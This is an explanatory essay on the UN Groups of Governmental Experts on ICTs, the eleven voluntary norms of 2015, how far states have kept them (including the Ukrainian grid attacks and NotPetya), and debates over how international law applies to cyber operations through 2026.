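# The UN cyber expert groups and the eleven norms of 2015 as a model for governing AI

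## The UN expert groups and their four consensus reports, 2010 to 2021

Between 2004 and 2021 the United Nations convened six small groups of government officials to study how states should behave when they use computers, networks and software against one another. UN documents call these information and communications technologies (ICTs). Four of the six groups agreed on a report. The best known is the 2015 report, in which experts from 20 countries recommended eleven voluntary norms, which describe how states should behave but create no legal duty. All 193 UN member states have since reaffirmed the four reports, and some writers on AI governance now propose a similar process for AI.

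### How a group works

Each group is formally called a Group of Governmental Experts, or GGE. The General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, passes a resolution that sets a subject and a deadline. The Secretary-General then sets up the group, aiming for geographical balance, and each chosen government names its own expert. In *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues*, Tiirmaa-Klaar (2021), who was Estonia's expert in the last group, describes intense competition for seats. The five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) always had one. For the other seats, the UN's disarmament office weighed region, expertise and negotiating experience.

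The experts in these groups speak for their governments. The members listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) include a special representative of the Russian president, a director general from Pakistan's joint military staff headquarters and a Mexican federal police attaché. That group held four one-week sessions, in July 2014 and in January, April and June 2015, for a total of twenty working days.

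The groups admitted no observers and published no summaries of their meetings, Marconi and Greco (2025) note in *Regulating Cyberspace*. Some of the people they interviewed thought a small, closed group could reach agreement more easily than a large one. Secrecy about weapons was probably another reason for meeting in private. When the subject first came up, no state with a sophisticated military wanted public scrutiny of what it could do, according to *The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017), a history from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Because the meetings were closed, the detailed accounts come from insiders. Tiirmaa-Klaar sat in the last group, and an adviser to the group before it wrote the UNIDIR history.

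A group adopts its report by consensus, so any one member can block it. Two of the six groups ended with no report. The rule also affects the wording of the reports that are adopted. Tiirmaa-Klaar recounts that in 2015 a single expert objected to naming international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armed conflicts are fought, and the term was left out. She also repeats a story that the 2010 group had a longer draft and dropped it at the last minute.

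A separate expert group with a similar name deals with lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It had no part in the ICT reports. Reaching Critical Will, which follows disarmament meetings, listed a session of the group in Geneva for 31 August to 4 September 2026.

| ICT group | States | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004–2005 | 15 | No report |
| 2009–2010 | 15 | Report A/65/201 |
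| 2012–2013 | 15 | Report A/68/98 |
| 2014–2015 | 20 | Report A/70/174, with the eleven norms |
| 2016–2017 | 25 | No report |
| 2019–2021 | 25 | Report A/76/135 |

### Russia's resolution and a group that could not agree

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998, when it introduced a draft resolution on information security in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that handles disarmament. Two years later it proposed principles as the basis for a new legal instrument or code of conduct, which would protect the "information environment" and outlaw "information weapons". According to UNIDIR, Russian officials were worried about Western dominance of the IT industry and about the American lead in military technology that the 1991 Gulf War had shown.

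Western governments distrusted the plan. It covered information itself as well as the networks that carry it, which they saw as a threat to human rights. It gave the central role to governments and did not mention the companies and technical organisations that run much of the internet. Some states also thought a disarmament committee was the wrong place for a subject that touched on trade, policing and intellectual property, but attempts to move it to other committees failed. Russia then suggested a GGE to keep the discussion going.

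The first group, with 15 states, met in 2004 and 2005 but could not agree on a report. Tiirmaa-Klaar blames the failure on the permanent members of the Security Council, who would not settle on a direction, and on a general lack of interest. Few ministers thought about network security at the time, and most governments left it to their IT departments.

That changed in 2007, when three weeks of attacks flooded Estonian banks, media and government websites with traffic during a dispute over a Soviet war memorial. Similar attacks hit Georgia during its war with Russia in 2008. Tiirmaa-Klaar, an Estonian diplomat, attributes both campaigns to Russia and notes the irony that such attacks led more states to support Russia's annual resolutions on the subject.

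### The reports of 2010 and 2013

The second group began in 2009, as a new American administration was trying to "reset" relations with Moscow. It again had 15 members, and a Russian diplomat, Andrey Krutskikh, chaired it. In a short report, the experts acknowledged that states, as well as criminals and terrorists, could be the source of ICT threats. They warned that without a shared understanding of acceptable conduct, one government might misread another in a crisis. They recommended modest remedies: more dialogue, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, help for poorer countries, and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states.

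The 2013 report went much further. The 15 experts agreed that international law, in particular the UN Charter, applies to states' use of ICTs, that sovereignty covers the infrastructure on a state's territory, and that states must not use proxies to commit wrongful acts. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, the report was the first document to contain all four elements that diplomats later treated as a single framework: international law, voluntary norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building, which means helping states acquire the skills and institutions to protect themselves. The experts reached this agreement in a year of revelations about mass surveillance and state-sponsored espionage.

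### Binding rules or voluntary norms: the 2015 compromise

The drafting reflected a disagreement that has lasted since 1998. Russia wanted new binding rules, eventually a treaty, based on state sovereignty and non-interference. China took a similar position, and the two proposed a code of conduct in 2011. The United States and its allies argued that existing law was enough if states applied it, and that voluntary norms could fill in the detail. They feared that the code would give governments control over online content and the running of the internet, and make censorship seem legitimate.

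The two camps were never quite uniform, and they did not include every UN member. Marconi and Greco record that South Africa favours legally binding obligations, that India supported both the American and the Russian proposals at one point, and that many developing countries stayed largely neutral. China has also differed from Russia, calling in 2021 for states to carry out the existing framework and for new norms.

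Six states (China, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan) sent the Secretary-General a revised version of the code of conduct in a letter dated 9 January 2015, three days before the fourth group's second session opened in Geneva. Of the six, only China and Russia had experts in the group.

In the 2015 United Nations report, the experts found wording that each side could accept without giving up its position on a treaty. For the Western members, they introduced all eleven recommendations as "voluntary, non-binding norms" and wrote that norms do not seek to prohibit anything international law otherwise allows. For Russia and China, they put sovereign equality and non-intervention among the legal principles "of central importance" and confirmed each state's jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure on its territory. They also gave the proposed code of conduct its own one-sentence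 paragraph, in which they "noted" it without commenting on its merits. They added that "additional norms could be developed over time".

It is not obvious why they managed this in 2015, a year after Russia had seized Crimea. Tiirmaa-Klaar concludes that groups succeed when tensions between the leading powers are low or when those powers otherwise share an interest in agreeing. The second condition could explain almost any success. Christopher Painter, the first US cyber envoy, was more specific about 2015, telling her that both Washington and Moscow saw value in setting out a framework and in keeping the GGE going.

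### Two forums at once

The next group, enlarged to 25 states, ended in 2017 without a report, mainly because its members disagreed about international law. In 2018 the General Assembly passed rival resolutions from the United States and Russia. The American resolution created a sixth GGE, and the Russian one created an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiating body that any member state could join.

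Russia's argument was about legitimacy. Its representatives said they wanted an end to "club agreements", and the membership lists lend some support to the complaint. Across all six GGEs, 44 states held a seat at least once and 149 never did. Germany was the only country besides the Security Council's five permanent members to sit in every group. Western governments suspected that Russia would use the larger forum to reopen what the experts had agreed and to push for a treaty.

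According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, when the OEWG first met in September 2019, most of the newcomers insisted that they were building on the earlier reports, not starting from scratch. The working group adopted its own consensus report in March 2021. Johanna Weaver, the Australian expert, told Tiirmaa-Klaar that states between the two camps had said publicly and repeatedly that failure was not an option, and that no great power wanted to be blamed for a failure.

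The sixth GGE finished on 28 May 2021, after two sessions in person and two online. Its report, the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), mainly adds guidance on how to carry out each of the eleven norms. The experts again noted the code of conduct, and this time also noted "the possibility of future elaboration of additional binding obligations, if appropriate", a phrase closer to the Russian position than anything in the 2015 text. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, Western states gained passages on international law and attribution (establishing who is responsible for an operation), China gained language on supply chains, and developing countries gained more on cooperation and capacity-building. Russia also obtained a mention of a new OEWG.

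### From twenty experts to every member state

A GGE report does not by itself commit states to anything. The experts make recommendations, and the General Assembly decides what to do with them. In December 2015 the Assembly adopted resolution 70/237 by consensus, calling on all member states to be guided by the 2015 report in their use of ICTs. States that had never seen a draft or had a chance to negotiate the eleven norms line by line thereby accepted them as a guide.

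The first OEWG, which was open to every member state, reaffirmed the framework in its report of March 2021. This gave wider support to a framework that the smaller GGEs had mostly drafted, but open participation also meant that the text contained little new. Marconi and Greco judge that the working group largely repeated the GGE reports and moved the unresolved questions into a summary by the chair, which states did not have to approve.

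A second OEWG ran from 2021 to 2025 and held eleven substantive sessions. In the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025), adopted on 11 July, states reaffirmed all four GGE reports by year and recalled the eleven norms, by which they said states "have committed to be guided". This commitment is political, and states reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter anyone's legal obligations. On binding rules, they agreed only to keep discussing whether existing law has gaps. Proposals for new norms also remained under discussion.

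### The Global Mechanism

The July 2025 report also settled the design of a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Russia and its partners had proposed a standing OEWG that would work towards a treaty. France and Egypt led a rival plan, the Programme of Action, which focused on carrying out existing commitments, and in 2022 the First Committee backed it by 157 votes to 6, with 14 abstentions. Its supporters still needed Russia's agreement to get a single forum. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, from the European think tank interface, counts the outcome as a success for the Western camp because much of the structure follows the Programme of Action. Marconi and Greco had found an earlier draft by the chair closer to the Russian model of a single, state-led track that decides by consensus.

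The Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states hold a week of formal plenary meetings and a week of meetings in two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on capacity-building. A review conference follows in the fifth year. The thematic groups are informal and can only send recommendations to the plenary. Companies, universities and most other outside organisations need accreditation, and a single state can hold it up by objecting. The chair then consults for up to three months, but only a consensus can override the objection.

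The first substantive session, chaired by Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, took place in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, after an organisational session in March. States adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027 without objection, according to UNIDIR's meeting summaries, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. López named Australia and Egypt to lead the first thematic group, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the second. States including Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all member states should have elected or approved these four leaders. Some states also complained about objections to accrediting outside organisations, but others defended the objections as part of the agreed rules.

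Delegates spent much of the week on familiar subjects such as ransomware and attacks on critical infrastructure, the systems that essential services depend on. Several delegations described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, and some speakers asked the Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's separate discussions of AI governance. The Hindi service of CRI (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported during the session that China had submitted a position paper adding "digital sovereignty" to its earlier principle of cyber sovereignty.

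The two thematic groups are due to hold their first meetings in New York from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity dedicated thematic groups (DTGs) 2026*. Both will start with critical infrastructure. The first group will cover new threats to it, and the second will cover the basic capacities states need to protect it.

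## The eleven norms of 2015 and how far states have kept them

Critical infrastructure, where both thematic groups will begin, is also the subject of three of the eleven norms. The norms are listed from (a) to (k) in paragraph 13 of the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015), and take up little more than a page. Norms (c), (f) and (k) are restraints on things a state should not do or allow. The other eight describe things a state should do, mostly cooperating with other states, protecting systems and people, and sharing information about security flaws.

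| Kind | Norm | What states should do | Words that limit it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restraint | (c) | Not allow the use of their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs | "knowingly" |
| Restraint | (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure or disrupt its services to the public, and not support others who do | "contrary to its obligations under international law"; "intentionally" |
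| Restraint | (k) | Not harm the systems of another state's emergency response teams, and not use such teams for attacks | "knowingly support"; "authorized" teams |
| Cooperation | (a) | Work together to make ICTs more secure and to prevent harmful practices | none |
| Cooperation | (b) | Weigh all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard attribution is | "consider" |
| Cooperation | (d) | Share information, help one another and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs | "consider how best" |
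| Cooperation | (h) | Help a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and act against such attacks from their own territory | "appropriate requests"; "due regard for sovereignty" |
| Protection | (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression | none |
| Protection | (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | "appropriate measures" |
| Protection | (i) | Keep the supply chain for ICT products trustworthy, and stop the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | "reasonable steps"; "seek to prevent" |
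| Reporting | (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of security flaws, and share the remedies | "encourage" |

The emergency response teams in norm (k) are the technical staff who help a country's organisations detect cyberattacks and recover from them. Under the norm, states should not attack each other's teams or use their own to attack others, which resembles the protection of medics in wartime.

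### What the qualifiers leave out

A government that does not know a criminal group is renting a server in its country has not breached norm (c), which covers only what a state "knowingly" allows. The 2015 experts did not explain what counts as knowing, but their successors did in the 2021 United Nations report. They wrote that a state should take reasonable steps, within its capacity, to end a wrongful act once it is aware of the act or another state notifies it in good faith, even if the activity is only passing through its territory. The state need not monitor everything on its networks, and acknowledging a notification does not mean accepting the accusation.

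This still lets a government avoid acting by choosing not to look. *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak 2026), a study of how the European Union carries out the norms, quotes a 2024 declaration in which the member states went further, saying that a state must act once it knows "or ought to have known" about the activity. They meant this as a statement of existing law, but other governments dispute that it is.

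Norm (f) has two qualifiers, and the legal one matters more. Read literally, the norm covers only attacks that are "contrary to" a state's legal obligations, so a government that believes its operation is lawful can believe it complies with the norm. The experts left this phrase out of the summary at the front of the report, so the version there is stronger than the one in paragraph 13 and reads like a plain rule against damaging critical infrastructure.

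The other qualifier, "intentionally", seems to excuse accidents, such as malicious software that spreads further than its makers planned. But the word stands before "damages", and it is unclear whether it also applies to "otherwise impairs". If it does not, a state that carelessly shuts down a foreign hospital has broken the norm. The 2021 experts repeated the wording without settling the point.

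The experts were more helpful on what counts as critical infrastructure. Each state decides for itself, but the experts named health care, energy, water, education, finance, transport, telecommunications and elections as examples and added that leaving a sector off the list did not condone attacks on it. An attacker may still not know what the victim considers critical. In 2015 the experts had suggested that states voluntarily publish which categories they include.

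The phrase "reasonable steps" in norm (i) is very vague. In 2021 the experts suggested options such as national rules for managing supply-chain risk, independent certification of products, and laws against planting backdoors. No outside body decides whether a state has done enough.

The proviso in paragraph 10, that norms do not prohibit what international law allows, limits all eleven. The norms therefore do not rule out a state at war disabling an enemy power station by computer, in circumstances where it could lawfully have bombed the station. The proviso applies even to norm (k), which contains no reference to law and reads as a flat ban. A government that found a lawful way to disable an enemy's response team could cite paragraph 10 in its defence.

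The norms still provide a standard for judging states' conduct. In paragraph 10 of their report, the 2015 experts wrote that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". Their successors repeated most of that paragraph in 2021 but dropped this clause, though they added a call for states to refrain from using ICTs in ways "not in line with the norms".

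The rest of the 2021 guidance is mainly practical. For norm (h), the experts suggested standard forms for requesting help and responding to requests, and noted that a state offering help need not guarantee a result. For norm (j), they suggested legal protection for researchers who look for security flaws, and curbs on the commercial trade in those flaws. On attribution, they wrote that accusations "should be substantiated" and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough to blame its government. Nearly all of this is phrased as something states "could" or "may" do. The guidance gives governments that want to follow the norms a place to start, but it assigns no one to check whether states comply.

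### Norm (f) and two attacks on Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, five months after the UN published the report, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the norms. The same day, intruders cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments, then stolen passwords that gave them access to the control systems. On the day of the attack they logged in remotely and opened circuit breakers at one substation after another. They also wiped computers and flooded a call centre with calls. Staff restored power within hours, largely by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

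Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, but the country's Western partners took more than four years to do so formally. The EU named a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, when it imposed sanctions in July 2020, and the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers that October. Russia denied involvement. Hackers had already struck the grid again in December 2016, cutting power to part of Kyiv.

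If the attribution is right, the case fits norm (f) about as well as any case could. Electricity is critical infrastructure on any list, the intruders plainly meant to cause the blackout, and the accused are officers of a state. The one open point is whether the attack violated international law, which is a condition of the norm. Governments have not agreed on which rule such a blackout breaks, and Russian and Ukrainian forces were already fighting in eastern Ukraine. It would be a little unfair to make too much of the attack's date, since the planning began before the General Assembly had endorsed the norms, but that excuse does not apply to the 2016 attack.

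The NotPetya attack of June 2017 was far more destructive. Its makers tampered with an update for a Ukrainian tax-accounting program, so companies installed the malicious code themselves. The code then spread between machines on its own, scrambling data beyond recovery while displaying a fake ransom demand. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and transport, then reached companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. American officials put the damage at about 10 billion dollars.

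Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya on 15 February 2018, nearly eight months after the attack, and several allies joined them. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences, but its short statement did not mention the norms. The United States imposed sanctions in March 2018. The EU sanctions and the American charges of 2020 covered NotPetya as well as the blackout. None of the six officers charged has stood trial.

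The ambiguity over "intentionally" matters here because the damage in Ukraine looks deliberate, but much of the damage elsewhere may have been spillover. If the word applies to the whole sentence, Russia could argue that the disruption of foreign ports and hospitals falls outside norm (f), however reckless it was. Norm (i) fits the method better, since the attackers hid a harmful function in a trusted product. But it describes steps to keep supply chains safe and does not explicitly prohibit states from corrupting them.

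Norm (f) also does not clearly cover code that a state plants in another's critical infrastructure for use in a future crisis, a newer kind of operation. Until the code runs, it has damaged nothing. At the OEWG in February 2025, the United States accused China of planting access in infrastructure networks for this purpose, and China's delegate asked whether the Americans could promise that they had never done the same. Louise Marie Hurel recounts the exchange in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a 2025 collection from RUSI, a London defence institute. In RUSI's *UN Norms*, a 2026 commentary, James Lewis, who advised the 2015 experts on behalf of UNIDIR, proposes a norm against such planting in peacetime. He also points out that UN negotiators have routinely excluded espionage from their talks, and that no major power will give up offensive operations.

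### Directories, checklists and laws

Governments have done much more about cooperation and protection. The most tangible result is a global directory that officials can use to find their counterparts in other countries during an incident. The 2015 experts proposed it alongside the norms, as a confidence-building measure. States agreed in 2022 to set it up, and it opened on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states (Dominioni, *Confidence-building measures*, 2026). In June 2024 the UN's disarmament office ran the first "ping" test, an email that contacts had to acknowledge within 24 hours. The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025. The number of participating states was 116 in February 2025 (Digital Watch, *Agenda item 5*, 2025) and has since passed 120.

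The directory could make norm (c) easier to apply, since a victim has to know whom to notify. But a reply to a test email shows only that someone reads the inbox, and reveals little about how a government accused of an attack would respond. Some states also objected to any use of the directory to pass political judgement on others. Vanuatu has only a handful of officials, who must answer several such networks at once. Its delegate told the Global Mechanism that confidence does not come from the number of channels but from "the certainty of what happens when one is used", according to a United Nations transcript. In his RUSI commentary, Lewis considers the UN's confidence-building measures largely symbolic, because most of the participants were never likely to attack one another.

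Russia supports the directory. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), by the Russian information-security association NAIIS, reports that the Russian delegation pressed in July 2026 for improvements to the directory and for legally binding agreements.

Few governments have shown publicly how their own laws and strategies match the norms. Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom as states that have published papers linking domestic measures to specific norms. UNIDIR runs a national survey for the same purpose, and Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers. A state can document its laws in detail and still face accusations about its conduct, as Russia does from governments that say its military has attacked power grids.

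States have not yet agreed on a common checklist. The chair of the second OEWG drafted one, drawing in part on the 2021 guidance. Cuba and Iran opposed it, and Egypt, Russia and the United States had reservations, according to Kastelic's UNIDIR chapter on the OEWG's debates, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (2026). In 2025 states agreed only to keep working on the checklist. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had published its own checklist that February.

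Pawlak's study is the most detailed attempt to trace the norms into law and policy. He checked EU legislation, policies and institutions against each norm and identified 55 supporting activities. One is a directive that requires member states to set up incident response teams and companies in 18 sectors to report serious incidents. Another is a law that requires manufacturers to fix security flaws in their products. He found the EU strongest on protecting critical infrastructure and weakest on the restraints.

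Pawlak counts a measure if it matches a norm's aims, whatever the reason for adopting it, and he excludes national legislation. Some of the measures he counts are older than the norms of 2015, so the norms cannot have caused them. The EU's cybercrime rules go back to discussions in the early 1990s, and Europol opened its cybercrime centre in 2013. Pawlak allows for this with a category he calls "alignment", in which states carry out a norm by projecting what they already do at home onto the international level. Diplomacy often works this way, but it means that the figure of 55 measures the overlap between EU policy and the norms rather than the norms' influence.

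The count is least informative about norm (f). Pawlak lists a position on international law, a doctrine for cyber defence and the establishment of a cyber command as activities that support the norm, but a cyber command could also help a state attack another country's power grid. Under norm (k), he acknowledges that no EU-wide rule prohibits malicious activity against foreign response teams. Member states are responsible for national security, so any evidence of restraint would mostly be in national files, which he did not set out to examine.

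Pawlak interprets the result in two ways. EU institutions rarely mention the norms when they adopt these measures, which suggests that the norms had little effect. But the institutions may also have absorbed the norms so fully that they don't need to mention them. The second explanation is possible, but the lack of mentions is not evidence for it, because the norms would also go unmentioned if they had no effect.

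### Do voluntary norms change behaviour?

Sceptics can point to Ukraine, where intruders blacked out part of the country on the day the Assembly endorsed the norms and again a year later. The governments that blamed Russia for the first attack took years to do so, and their sanctions fell on people and agencies with little to lose in the West. Kastelic records that Russia, Cuba and Nicaragua were among the states that called voluntary norms ineffective. Russia argued that voluntary norms benefit only the states with the most advanced capabilities. Canada, Estonia, Germany, Poland and the United States replied that the real problem is that states do not comply with existing rules. Both groups think compliance has been poor, but they disagree about whether a treaty would improve it. No state is on record as opposing the norms themselves.

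Defenders of the norms answer that a breach does not make a norm meaningless, since states break binding treaties too. On this view, the eleven norms give states a shared standard. A victim can say that an attack violates a norm the attacker's government has accepted, and other states can agree without first settling a legal argument. Hurel notes in the RUSI collection that France cited violations of the norms in its first public attribution, and that Czechia has done the same. Many EU statements on cyberattacks also refer to the UN framework. Lewis holds a version of this view. He calls the lack of accountability the "chief problem" for cyber norms but expects them to provide a framework for stability in the long run.

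Defenders of the norms are right that breaches alone prove little. But their own claim is also weaker than it sounds, because naming a breach is useful only if something follows from it. NotPetya was the obvious occasion to invoke norm (f), yet the White House condemned the attack without citing it. Later statements cite the norms more readily, which shows that diplomats have learned to use them. The public record contains almost nothing on whether anyone who plans operations has changed a target as a result.

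Voluntary rules can work under some conditions. Lewis's RUSI commentary cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement among states that agree not to spread missile technology. He finds very few breaches and credits a shared view of the danger and the members' willingness to pool intelligence. The 2015 pledge between the United States and China not to steal commercial secrets by computer lacked that foundation. By his account, it collapsed within months, partly because the two governments disagreed about which thefts national security could justify. The comparison suggests that the voluntary form matters less than whether the powerful states want the same thing and can see what the others are doing, and the eleven norms meet neither condition well.

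Better evidence could come from inside governments. In 2021 the experts encouraged states to put operations that might affect foreign critical infrastructure under "comprehensive review and oversight". A government could provide direct evidence of restraint by publishing its review procedure, or by declassifying a case in which reviewers stopped an operation because of norm (f), but governments are unlikely to release much of this soon.

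Researchers could also compare how often different kinds of targets are attacked. If the norms restrain states, attacks on emergency response teams and power grids should have become rarer since 2015 relative to attacks on targets that no norm protects, among states with similar capabilities. But many operations never come to light, and governments may spare a power grid because they fear retaliation or want to save their access to it for a war.

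The claim that norms help to punish offenders is easier to test, because the material is public. Researchers could collect official attributions since 2015, separate those that cite a norm from those that do not, and compare how many states joined each one, what penalties followed and whether the accused government repeated the conduct. They would have to match cases of similar severity, since governments may cite norms only for the worst attacks. They could also record how accused governments reply. So far, these governments have mostly denied responsibility or, like China in February 2025, turned the accusation around, and both replies imply that the conduct is shameful. If governments began to admit such attacks and defend them as normal, the case for the norms would be much weaker.

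## The agreement that international law applies, from cyber operations to military AI

Norm (f) covers an attack on critical infrastructure only if the attack also breaches international law, so what the norm prohibits depends on what the law forbids. The experts dealt with the law in a separate part of their reports. Most of the argument over that part has been about the sentence saying that international law applies to cyber operations, and what follows from it.

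### The legal paragraphs of 2013, 2015 and 2021

In 2010 the experts wrote only that "existing agreements include norms relevant to the use of ICTs", which committed nobody to anything. Three years later, in paragraph 19 of the 2013 report, they agreed that "international law, and in particular the Charter of the United Nations, is applicable". Both passages are in UNIDIR's *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior*, which collects the legal paragraphs of each report. The Charter, the UN's founding treaty, bans the threat or use of force between states and preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. After 2013, a government could no longer easily claim that international law did not apply to its cyber operations, but the experts had not agreed on what any particular rule required.

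In 2015 the experts listed the principles they considered most important: sovereign equality, the peaceful settlement of disputes, the ban on the use of force, respect for human rights, and non-intervention in other states' affairs. They also "noted" the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction "where applicable". These four principles are the core of international humanitarian law, a term that one expert had kept out of the report. Distinction, for example, requires armed forces to tell military targets apart from civilians.

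The experts treated self-defence in a similar way, but avoided the term. They acknowledged that states have an "inherent right" to act within the limits of the Charter and other international law, and asked for further study. Article 51 of the Charter uses the phrase "inherent right" for self-defence.

The experts wrote that states "must not" use proxies to commit wrongful acts, but only that states "should seek to ensure" that other groups do not use their territory for such acts. Lawyers call the second expectation due diligence. By writing "should" in a paragraph about law, the experts left open whether due diligence is a legal duty.

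The UN experts finally named humanitarian law in their 2021 report, noting that it "applies only in situations of armed conflict". They added that recalling its principles does not legitimise conflict, and that "how and when" the principles apply needed more study. Vihul, who advised Estonia's delegation to the expert groups, calls this report the high point of agreement on the law in *International Cyber Law Strategy for the UN Global Mechanism* (2026). She reads the passage as explicit recognition that humanitarian law covers cyber operations in armed conflict. Her reading is fair, but the word "only" also suited governments that were reluctant to apply humanitarian law to cyber operations.

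The agreement then weakened when the second OEWG left the explicit reference to humanitarian law out of its 2025 report. The group did reaffirm the 2021 report as a whole, so the reference still stands.

### What the experts left open

A state that suffers an armed attack may respond with military force. Few governments doubt that a cyber operation could reach that level, for example by opening a dam and flooding a town. Many compare the scale and effects of an operation with those of a conventional attack. The comparison works less well when a bank stops working or a ministry loses its data without physical damage. France said in 2019 that an operation without physical damage could still be a use of force.

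Even governments that agree on this may disagree about when a state may respond with force. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks, which give a state the right of self-defence. The United States has long claimed that right against any unlawful use of force.

Most cyber operations fall well below this level, so the dispute over sovereignty matters more in practice. Governments disagree about whether violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself, or whether sovereignty is only the idea behind more specific rules such as non-intervention, which a state breaks by coercing another. Britain's attorney general took the second view in 2018. The African Union's common position of 2024 treats any unauthorised access by one state to ICT infrastructure on another's territory as unlawful. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copied a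 ministry's files would break international law on the African Union's view, but probably not on Britain's.

A victim may also respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that the law permits to make the attacker stop, such as disabling a server in the attacker's country. They must be proportionate, must not involve force, and may target only the state responsible. The victim normally has to give notice first, which some governments consider unworkable when an operation lasts minutes. Estonia has said that other states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has said they may not.

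### Cuba, the United States and the failure of 2017

The 2016–2017 group tried to say more about these questions but produced only a procedural report. At its last session, on 23 June 2017, Cuba's representative, Miguel Rodríguez, accused some members of wanting to turn cyberspace into a "theater of military operations", in a statement his government then published. He said the draft equated malicious use of ICTs with an armed attack and so would allow self-defence under Article 51. He also objected that it would legitimise unilateral punishment, including sanctions and military action, by states that merely claimed to be victims. He rejected the paragraph on humanitarian law, saying that applying that law would make war by computer seem acceptable.

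The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied the same day. She argued that a report that discussed peaceful settlement but left out a victim's lawful responses would not deter anyone, and that states would not learn from it that the law also limits how they may respond. She concluded that the members who refused to affirm these rules believed they could act with "no limits or constraints on their actions".

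Cuba's objection about self-defence is serious. Once governments accept that an operation can be an armed attack, a powerful state can claim to have suffered one, cite secret evidence about who did it, and use force. No international body exists to check the claim. Cuba's objection about humanitarian law is much weaker, because that law binds both sides whoever started the war and gives neither a right to fight. Brazil's delegate pointed out in July 2026 that if applying humanitarian law endorsed war, the law's existence would legitimise the use of force.

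It is harder to say how far the law alone explains the failure. Vihul writes that disagreements over countermeasures, self-defence and humanitarian law were significant enough to contribute to it. In *International law*, a history of the later OEWG debates, Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026) cite a UN record that lists the lack of consensus on how the law applies as one reason among others.

### National positions and the debate of July 2026

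Because the groups could not settle what the law means, governments have begun to publish their own interpretations. In 2021 the UN issued a 142-page compendium of positions from members of the sixth GGE. By October 2026, 37 states had published a position, fewer than one in five UN members, according to Khotcholava (2026) in a UNIDIR article, *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*. The European Union puts the figure at more than 100 by including every country covered by its own common position or the African Union's. Both counts are defensible, but a common position is a weaker guide than a national one to what each government would argue in a dispute.

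Many small states do not have the staff to write a legal position. Kiribati sent three people to the Global Mechanism in July 2026. Its delegate said that the official who would draft its position was in the room and "is also the officer who must do everything else". The delegate also described international law as the country's only defence, since Kiribati can neither deter an attack nor retaliate.

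In the legal debate on 22 July, transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a wide majority supported applying existing law, while a smaller group raised familiar doubts. Switzerland, speaking for 33 states from several regions, regretted the loss of the humanitarian-law wording in 2025 and asked for discussions of realistic cases, such as attacks on hospitals and water systems. Cuba repeated its 2017 argument almost unchanged, rejecting any "automatic" application of the law, and Venezuela agreed. China asked for "greater prudence" with humanitarian law, arguing that cyber conflict blurs the line between civilians and combatants, and more so when technology companies take part. Russia said that the special features of digital technology rule out the full and automatic application of existing law, and called for a treaty.

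Governments on both sides of the treaty debate have doubted that existing law applies automatically. Israel opposes a treaty and accepts that existing law applies, but its delegate warned against presuming that rules made for the physical world work the same way for data. Algeria, by contrast, said that humanitarian law fully applies and that states should also negotiate a binding instrument. Brazil saw no contradiction in holding both views.

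Iran's delegate argued for new rules by saying that if existing law were enough, states would not have needed to negotiate the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025. But that convention is mainly about how states prosecute criminals and share evidence. It shows that police cooperation needed a treaty, not that the law on states' own operations has gaps.

The United States told the United Nations meeting that existing law "remains fit for purpose" and that it would not support language suggesting otherwise. It also described some proposals for legal discussion as a "stalking horse for treaty-making". The same worry had already kept the Mechanism from having a separate thematic group on international law. Many countries wanted the group, but it was "effectively vetoed out", according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank. In 2017 the United States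 had complained that others would not discuss how the law applies, but by 2026 it was wary of where that discussion might lead. Vihul expects the subject to get about one day a year in the plenary. She suggests that states work through sample incidents and record where they agree and differ, without needing consensus on each answer.

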